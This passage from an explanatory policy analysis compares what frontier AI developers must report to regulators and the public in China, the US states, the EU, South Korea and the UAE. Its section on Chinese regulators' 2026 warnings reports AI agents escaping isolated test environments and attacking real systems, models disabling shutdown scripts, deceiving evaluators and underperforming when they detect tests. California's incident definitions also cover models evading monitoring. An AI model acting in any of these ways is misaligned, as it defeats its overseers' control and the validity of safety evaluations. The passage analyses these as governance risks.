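| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Nothing that obliges xAI to act | Law enforcement | None binding | "May" |
| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | No finding; engagement on standards | Government agencies | Not applicable | Promises engagement, not reports |
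| NAVER, AI Safety Framework 2.0 | No finding; general cooperation | AI Safety Institute and other bodies | Not applicable | Describes current practice |

### What the companies told the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute has asked companies whether they have a formal, written policy that requires them to notify outside authorities when tests show that a model exceeds their own "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if they will never release the model. This is a good question because it distinguishes a test result from an incident and covers models that the public may never hear about.

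In the July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and xAI answered that they had no such policy. Zhipu, now Z.ai, answered that its policy requires prompt disclosure to a regulator, but it did not choose the option that adds a public statement once it is safe to make one.

OpenAI and Z.ai repeated their earlier answers in the 2026 survey. Google DeepMind chose "Other" and quoted its clause, and the published results show no answer from Anthropic or Meta. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return the survey that year. So the only company to report a mandatory notification policy in either survey is Chinese.

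That result should be treated with some caution because Z.ai has no published framework, so outsiders don't know what risk it considers unacceptable and can't tell when the policy would apply. Its answers about the framework are also inconsistent. In 2025 it described the framework as published and being implemented, but in 2026 it said it had not published one. Z.ai may have interpreted the questions loosely or had its legal duties in mind, since Chinese law already requires AI providers to report some incidents to the authorities.

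In both surveys, Z.ai reported having contact points with government agencies and a 24-hour communication protocol for specific risks, such as biological or cyber threats. xAI did not select that option in 2025. OpenAI described its incident response in its own words both times, mentioning coordination between its internal teams but no government contacts. Z.ai therefore quite plausibly has closer working links with its regulators than these two American companies reported. It is harder to judge whether Z.ai would have to tell them about a dangerous test result. Z.ai could settle this by publishing the wording of its policy, without revealing any test results.

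## What must developers in China file with regulators, and how much does the public see?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services, runs two procedures for developers in China, and a typical public chatbot must go through both. In an algorithm filing, a company describes an algorithm that affects what people see online, and it can do this after the service has launched. Generative AI registration is stricter, because a company must assess the safety of its chatbot or image generator against a long list of risks and wait for approval before offering it to the public.

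### The algorithm filing

The filing requirement predates the chatbot boom and comes from rules that four government bodies, including the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, issued on 31 December 2021 (China Law Translate, *Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services*, 2022). They apply to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could sway public debate or get people to act together. This includes a short-video feed, for example, but not a factory's scheduling software. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, sound and video, extended the filing requirement to generative tools.

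Under Article 24, in the translation quoted in ChinaTalk's *sb 1047 with socialist characteristics*, a provider has 10 working days from the start of the service to report its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the "content intended to be publicized". A service can therefore run for two weeks before the CAC receives anything.

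The Carnegie Endowment (2022), a US think tank, found in the registry's user manual that companies must also list their data sets and assess the security of their algorithm. Neither item appears in the public entries, and Carnegie couldn't tell whether the self-assessments were cursory or comprehensive. It also found that the filing does not appear to give the government direct access to a company's algorithms or code, although some observers had assumed it did. The requirements may have changed since 2022, because ChinaTalk describes the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing.

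Once the paperwork is complete, the authorities have 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish an entry, which is a shorter version of the filing. The company proposes the entry's text, so it is closer to a product description than to an inspection report.

### Generative AI registration

The second procedure grew out of interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023. Under Article 17, generative services that could influence public opinion need a safety assessment as well as the algorithm filing. The measures don't describe an approval procedure in detail, and the CAC has developed most of it in practice.

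A company applies to the CAC office for the place where it is registered, so MiniMax would apply in Shanghai. The local office forwards the application to the central CAC, which makes the final decision before the service joins the public list. A WIRED article excerpted in Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom* describes this process but calls all of it the algorithm registry. That registry is separate, though easy to confuse with this process because both use the same phrase about public opinion and both end in a public list. The 31 risk categories that WIRED mentions come from the safety assessment for generative AI, and a company that files a video feed's recommendation algorithm does not have to test for them.

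The CAC may learn about a service from an algorithm filing when the service is already running. Registration lets it keep a service off the market by withholding approval or asking for changes, a power that none of the company frameworks gives a government.

A service such as a travel company's chatbot usually needs only a lighter check by the local office if it simply calls a model someone else has already registered.

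### What the safety assessment contains

The assessment draws on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). Several companies that have to meet the standard helped draft it, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

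The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are types of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

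To test for these risks, a company writes banks of questions, asks the model a sample of them and checks the answers. It also checks samples of the training data.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions for human checks and 1,000 for automated checks | 90% in each check |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
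| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data free of illegal or "unhealthy" content | Not applicable | 4,000 items for human checks and 10% of all data for automated checks, for each type of data | 96% in the human check, 98% in the automated one |

The main bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions required, and the company can choose which risks the other 870 cover. The company must update the bank at least once a month.

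Suppose a company tests a text chatbot with the smallest samples allowed. Its staff read 1,000 answers and find a listed risk in 70, for a passing score of 93%. Filtering software then checks 1,000 answers and flags 110, for a score of 89%. The company fails this part of the assessment even though the chatbot passed the human review.

The chatbot also refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%), which is enough. But it refuses 18 of the 300 questions it should answer (6%), which is over the 5% limit. A developer can't pass this last test by making the chatbot avoid politics and history altogether, because the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, culture and history, among other subjects.

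### Does the assessment cover weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control?

Almost all of the 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers, and none is about its ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or escape human control. The standard's cybersecurity rules require companies to protect a model from hackers by looking for backdoors and monitoring inputs for malicious attacks, but not to measure how much the model could help a hacker.

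An evaluator could fit some dangerous answers into the existing categories. For example, instructions for growing a virus might count as "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another", or as content that other laws prohibit. But no rule requires the evaluator to ask the model about viruses, and its answers would hardly affect whether it passes.

Suppose a company's bank of 2,000 questions does include 20 about dangerous viruses, under the health category. Its model gives useful answers to all 20 and harmless answers to everything else. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain about 10 of the 20, so the model would score about 99%. Even if the sample contained all 20, the model would score 98%, well above the 90% it needs. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, because its questions only have to cover the first two groups of risks, and the health category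 is in the fourth. The scores alone would give a regulator no reason to object, though a regulator who noticed the answers still could.

The pass mark makes more sense for the risks the standard was written for. If 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a mild stereotype, the harm is limited and the company can keep improving the model. But a single correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could be catastrophic, even if every other answer is safe. This is why US companies' frameworks set separate capability thresholds for each type of danger.

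Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found that China's first national standards on AI security focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, reported in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

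Chinese institutions test for dangerous abilities outside the registration process. Along with that report, CAICT published test results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and CAICT rated two models high risk and nine medium risk. Frontier safety frameworks are meant to act on results like these, but the national standard doesn't require such tests for approval.

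### What must companies report when something goes wrong?

The 2023 measures also require providers to report incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of Article 14, a provider that finds unlawful AI-generated content must promptly remove or disable it, retrain or adjust the model where necessary, and report it to the authorities. The provider must also report users who misuse the service. The deep synthesis rules add a duty to keep records and report illegal or harmful synthetic content to the CAC and other departments in a "timely" manner.

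Neither text gives a deadline in hours or days. Separate CAC rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident, such as a large data leak. An AI company may therefore have a precise deadline for reporting a hack, but only has to act promptly when its chatbot produces illegal content.

All these duties apply only after something has happened, so, like Anthropic's incident procedure, they probably don't cover a dangerous test result from an unreleased model. Z.ai's policy of prompt disclosure to a regulator would go further than these rules if it works as the company described.

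A standards body has also published guidelines for AI emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* says they create procedures and institutional foundations but mention frontier risks only briefly.

### What happens when a registered model changes?

Under the algorithm rules, a company has 10 working days to update its filing when the information in it changes. The national standard also requires providers to reassess safety after "important" updates and upgrades and to keep a record of each assessment. The standard doesn't define "important", and it doesn't require providers to send the new assessment to the CAC or wait for approval before releasing the update.

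According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, the authorities intended deep synthesis algorithm filings to track model updates, but only a few developers refiled in 2022 and 2023. The public registers list general model families, so they mostly don't show new versions.

This is a serious limitation for anyone interested in dangerous abilities, which can change a great deal between versions of the same model. A company might register a modest chatbot and, two years later, offer a much more capable model under the same name. The standard would require it to repeat the content tests, but outsiders would still see the same entry.

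### Downloadable weights and internal models

A model that a company uses only internally may never go through registration. The 2023 measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, and the national standard defines a generative AI service as one provided "to the public". ChinaTalk notes that the registry system doesn't cover companies' internal use of AI or their non-public research. A Chinese developer could therefore run a very capable model inside the company for months without having to file anything about it. These procedures have no equivalent of Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis of certain risky internal models within 30 days.

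The rules apply less clearly to developers that release models only as downloadable weights. CSET's translation defines a service provider as an organisation or individual that offers generative AI "in the form of interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A developer that only uploads weights offers neither a chat window nor a programming interface, so it probably falls outside the definition, though the "etc." gives regulators some room to disagree. Anyone who builds a public chatbot on the weights in China would be the provider and would have to deal with the CAC.

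The gap is smaller in practice for the best-known developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba release weights but also run public chatbots, so they have to register anyway. The gap matters more for laboratories with no public service and for users outside China, whom the registration rules were not designed to protect.

The government knows that open models pose particular problems. Version 3.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from the standards committee TC260, warns that people can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that developers can't deliver a fix to every copy. According to an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the framework also lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open-source models. The framework is guidance and doesn't close the gap in the registration rules. New export controls on AI followed in October 2026, but a headline in Concordia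 AI's newsletter described them as "not the end of open weight".

### What the CAC sees and what the public sees

ChinaTalk found that the registers have a single "DeepSeek" entry for both V3 and R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025. The entry does not include information on how DeepSeek tested R1. The published list of generative services is similarly brief, with the model, company, province and date of approval.

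The CAC receives far more than the public sees. An algorithm filing includes the list of data sets and the self-assessment, and an application for registration must show how the product avoids the 31 risks. Companies typically attach their safety assessment report, the rules for their data annotators, the list of keywords they block and the test questions. Officials can therefore see whether a chatbot scored 91% or 99%, while the public can tell only that the company obtained approval.

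The standard also requires providers to state publicly, for example on the homepage, which people, situations and uses the service is suitable for. They must tell users about the service's limitations and the personal data it collects, and give them a summary of the models and algorithms behind it. In weaker wording, the standard says providers should disclose which foundation model they use. It does not include test results among these disclosures.

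The regulator therefore has a lot of information about content risks, very little of which is public. The gap may be much smaller for frontier risks. For example, the public register doesn't show whether a Chinese model could help a novice make a virus, and the CAC's file might not either, because the assessment doesn't require anyone to test for it. Officials may learn more through informal contacts with developers, though the filings give them no particular reason to do so.

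### The regulator's 2026 warnings about loss of control

Chinese regulators have recently begun to talk about frontier risks much more directly. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, named five kinds of AI risk at a press conference, including "extreme loss of control", which Wang said requires great vigilance. Wang cited recent cases in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their isolated test environments and attacked real outside systems, according to 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wang also said that some frontier models had become much better at finding software vulnerabilities, which makes cyberattacks easier.

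Wang also spoke about biology, but more cautiously. Wang said AI makes it easier to enter ethically risky fields such as biology and genetics, which could lead to research that crosses ethical limits. Concordia AI reported the speech under a headline about loss of control and "AIxBio" risks. The headline is fair, though Wang's comments on biology were about research ethics and did not mention weapons.

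This is a noticeable change in emphasis from November 2025, when CAICT ranked loss of control as only a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CAICT and the CAC are different bodies, so this doesn't prove that either changed its position, but the incidents Wang cited had made the risk much less hypothetical.

Two weeks later, on 14 September, TC260 released version 3.0 of its governance framework. The committee prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The first version came out in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the second, released in 2025, discussed catastrophic risks in more depth.

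TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles. It warns that models may acquire system permissions without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It refers to reports of a model that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also covers agents that start a cyberattack on their own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task, and raises the possibility that self-improving AI systems will develop faster than people can control.

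These warnings cast doubt on the existing registration process, because a sample of 1,000 answers may reveal little about a model's later behaviour if the model can recognise a test and behave differently during it. TC260 concludes more generally that such behaviour creates new problems for the validity of safety evaluations. It also identifies a weakness of closed models, whose safety rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. That is an argument for more transparency from Chinese and American developers alike.

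Enforcement still concentrates on content. In early September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of unlawful or rule-breaking content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content harmful to minors. A campaign against misuse was likely to focus on these, so it is an incomplete measure of the CAC's priorities. But it does show how much capacity the CAC has to police content, and there is no comparable public record for dangerous capabilities.

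### Which texts bind developers?

The most detailed documents are not always the binding ones.

| Text | Status | Main requirement or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions, in force since 2022 | Binding | File within 10 working days; update the filing after changes |
| Deep synthesis provisions, in force since 2023 | Binding | File; report harmful synthetic content in a "timely" way |
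| Generative AI measures, in force since 2023 | Binding | Assess safety; report unlawful content and misuse |
| Content-labelling rules, in force since 2025 | Binding | Label AI-generated content |
| National standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended, but used in registration | Test for 31 risks |
| AI emergency response guidelines | Recommended | Prepare for and respond to incidents |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Recommended | Manage a wide range of risks, including loss of control |

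The national standard is harder to classify than the others. The "T" in "GB/T" marks it as a recommended standard, and the sizes of the question banks appear in an appendix of reference methods, but the main text requires the 90% pass mark. A company could in principle show that its service is safe in some other way, but that would be risky because the standard was written to support registration. CSET questions how enforceable the standard's more stringent measures are when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

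Framework 3.0 has much less force. Yicai's *如何评估人工智能可能被用于制造生物武器等风险？* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, asked about AI and biological weapons, described the framework as making "suggestions". Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview quoted by 华侨网 that it is not mandatory law but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Developers would be unwise to ignore it, but neither it nor the voluntary commitments of December 2024 require them to file anything.

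New legislation could change this, but probably not soon. Concordia AI found that the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law adds no new legal requirements. Zhou Hui, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants China to pass a comprehensive AI law and then give the central government the power to suspend the development of extremely risky systems. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether such a comprehensive law is needed. In October 2026, experts were still circulating drafts.

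A change in the technical standards may be more likely. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has held back from issuing more binding laws and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Concordia AI reported that TC260 set out plans in January 2025 for standards on loss of control and risk assessment. Such standards could gain force as the content tests did, which began as a TC260 technical document in February 2024, became a national standard in 2025 and now support registration. If TC260 wrote a test for loss of control and the CAC used it in the same way, developers would have to file their results even without a new law, though the public still might not see them.

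## What must developers report by law in the United States, the EU, South Korea and the UAE?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically on frontier AI. The EU and South Korea have broader AI laws with extra duties for the most capable models, and the UAE has neither. Most of these laws set a reporting deadline only for models that have caused serious harm, so a developer that discovers a dangerous ability before anyone has misused it often has no deadline for telling a government.

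### Who the California law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

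Neither test depends on where a developer has its headquarters. The revenue test would not exclude Alibaba or NAVER, but the computing test might. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may be much closer to it.

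### What California makes public

A large developer must publish a framework that addresses ten topics listed in the law, including capability thresholds, outside testing, the security of unreleased models and risks from internal use. The developer must also follow its framework, and the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't.

The penalty makes a company's firm promises enforceable, but the company still isn't bound to do anything by a clause about only what it "may" do. The penalty might even encourage companies to write weaker frameworks, since firm promises now carry a legal risk that vague ones don't.

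SB 53's penalty for breaking a framework also applies most clearly to the document a company publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate compliance document, so a promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is probably harder to enforce. SB 53 could still apply to such a promise, because it also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

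When a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report no later than the day of deployment. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough. The law therefore sets a release-day deadline, which Anthropic's policy lacks for most models. But it sets no minimum length for the summaries, so a developer could arguably comply with a paragraph.

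Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe the kind of material they removed and justify removing it. They must also keep the unredacted originals for five years. These requirements are stricter than Anthropic's and OpenAI's own redaction rules.

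### What only California's officials see

Developers send confidential reports to the state's emergency services office through an online portal run by Cal OES. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
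- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

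Only the fourth kind of incident can happen without injury or damage. SB 53 would not require an incident report if a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights and nobody had yet come to harm, or if a test showed that a model could help a novice make a virus. The California Legislature wrote in its findings that incident reports would help the government respond when dangerous new abilities emerge. The definition serves that aim poorly, because a model may have a dangerous ability for months before somebody uses it to hurt people.

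If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. This shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells Cal OES in writing that it will follow "another reasonable schedule". They are the main way California officials could learn about a dangerous model before its release. They don't cover risks from deployed models, and the law doesn't require the developer to submit the full assessment.

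Neither the incident reports nor the summaries are open to public records requests. Cal OES and the Attorney General can forward incident reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES must also publish an anonymised, aggregated annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The public will therefore learn roughly how many incidents there were, but probably not which companies had them.

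### New York and Illinois from 2027

The final text of New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies most of California's definitions and publication duties almost word for word. The most important change is to the deadline for reporting an incident, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

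New York's reporting period can also start earlier than California's. It begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. Suppose a company has strong evidence of an incident on 1 March but finishes its investigation on 20 March. Its New York report would be due on 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 20 March and so had until 4 April to report it.

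Developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's financial regulator before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not test results. The office will publish a list of developers that have filed. It can also add reporting or publication requirements, so New York could later require more than California without passing a new law.

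Illinois uses the same definition of an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as following one core template. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays two of the main duties, publishing a framework and hiring an outside auditor, until 2028.

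| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
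| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| First official report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The audit is Illinois's main addition. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state.

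This would give the public more information than Anthropic's policy guarantees, since a review under that policy can stay private. But the Illinois auditor checks compliance rather than safety, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

### The federal testing arrangement

No general US federal law requires developers to report incidents or publish their test results. The federal government instead relies on a testing arrangement that began with an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to create a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

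The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before the public release. The government and the developer choose together which partners get early access.

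This can give officials far more information than a written report would, because they can test the model themselves. But the order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The order also does not require incident reports, so it doesn't replace the state laws.

The White House framework for testing AI models was due by 1 August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August but had not published it. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to hand over key documents after reaching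 an agreement in September with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still don't know about the framework, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a body like the UK AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, regardless of what the companies' own frameworks say about cooperation.

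It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release, but Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Competitors that saw this happen have a strong reason to cooperate, even without a legal duty.

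This makes the US arrangement closer to China's than it appears from the two countries' laws. In both countries, officials may see a model before the public does, and the public learns little about what the officials find. China, however, has published the standard its developers must meet, while the US benchmark is classified.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now SpaceX's AI division.

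The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

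The auditors could start work a year before Illinois requires them. Their usefulness to outsiders will depend on who can read their findings, which Illinois law requires to be published within 30 days. A company that missed a date in a voluntary accord would not break any law.

### The EU

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three US states. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of these models. Releasing a model's weights doesn't exempt the developer from the systemic-risk duties.

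The Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. A developer that follows the Code writes a framework and then a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. The report describes the model, the tests, the safeguards, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer gives the Commission's AI Office the framework within five business days of confirming it, and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but must send an interim version first.

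The AI Office receives these documents without redactions, except where national security law requires them. For deployed models, California officials are entitled only to the same summaries as the public. The EU regulator therefore gets the kind of detailed justification for releasing a model that Anthropic shares with outside reviewers only in limited circumstances.

The public gets much less, because developers publish summarised versions of the framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary can leave out anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but it must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level. Developers don't need to publish a summary for a model that meets the code's test for being similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing model.

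The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm and is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

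The developer then updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These rules cover some cases that California's leave out. A developer would have to report stolen weights within five days even if nobody was harmed, and a single death is enough to require a report.

When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies outside the code must still report serious incidents, but the Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Google, that maximum is far larger than California's $1 million.

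### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations. Under the government's enforcement decree, the duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses risks with a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

An operator of such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act leaves the details of the submission to a ministry notice and doesn't require the operator to publish what it submits. The Act also doesn't set a deadline for reporting a particular incident.

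The public mainly sees notices and labels. Operators must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and must label its output. NAVER already promises something similar in its framework.

The safety duties almost certainly don't cover NAVER's known models. When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no Korean model met the criteria. Training compute also points to this conclusion. NAVER's HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, released in late 2025, has 32 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, a model of that size would reach 10^26 operations only if trained on about 520 trillion tokens, some 14 times the 36 trillion that Alibaba reported for its Qwen3 models. NAVER's safety reporting to its own government therefore remains largely voluntary.

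Foreign developers are more likely than Korean ones to reach the threshold. Those that meet certain size criteria, such as averaging a million daily users in Korea, must appoint a local representative, who also handles the safety submission. In principle, the ministry could learn more about OpenAI's models than about NAVER's.

The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year on fines, so it could issue the first no earlier than late January 2027. Until the grace period ends, it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000). An operator that failed to submit its safety results would face a fine only if it then ignored an order to correct the problem.

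### The UAE

The UAE has no general AI law, and no federal statute appears to require a developer to publish test results or report a dangerous model. Its 2024 AI charter sets out non-binding principles such as safety and transparency. Data protection and cybercrime laws apply to AI companies as they do to others, so they might require G42 to report a leak of personal data, but not a worrying result from testing a model on biology.

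G42's clearest reporting duty is instead to the US government. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy advanced American chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, on condition that it meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish the detailed terms, so outsiders can't check exactly what G42 must report.

The main purpose of such conditions is to keep the chips, and access to them, away from China and other restricted users. G42 probably has to show where the chips are and who uses them. The published conditions do not require it to report the abilities of models it trains on those chips. A dangerous G42 model could therefore run on closely monitored hardware without either government receiving its test results.

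### One incident in five places

Suppose a developer discovers on day 0 that its public chatbot has given a user expert-level help with making a biological weapon. The company serves users in all five places, meets every legal size threshold, and follows the EU code. As far as the company knows, the user hasn't made anything yet.

In California the company probably has no duty to report, because no harm has resulted. The 24-hour rule doesn't require a report either, since it applies only to critical safety incidents. The company can still call the police, and most companies surely would. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public safety.

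This isn't a serious incident in the EU either. But the discovery undermines the company's claim that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, so the code requires it to update its Model Report within a reasonable time. The company must then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, so neither deadline is a fixed number of days from day 0.

The Korean Act requires the company to have a system for responding, but sets no deadline for reporting this case to the ministry. No AI law in Abu Dhabi requires a report, though ordinary criminal law there or elsewhere might require anyone who knows of a planned attack to tell the police.

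China imposes the clearest reporting duty. Its 2023 measures apply whether or not anyone has been harmed. Weapon instructions would almost certainly count as unlawful content, so the company must report the matter to the authorities promptly, though there is no fixed deadline.

Now suppose the company learns on day 0 that the user has released the weapon and killed 60 people.

| Place | No known harm | 60 people dead |
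|---|---|---|
| California | Probably no report | Cal OES by day 15; police or another suitable authority by day 1 if lives are still at imminent risk |
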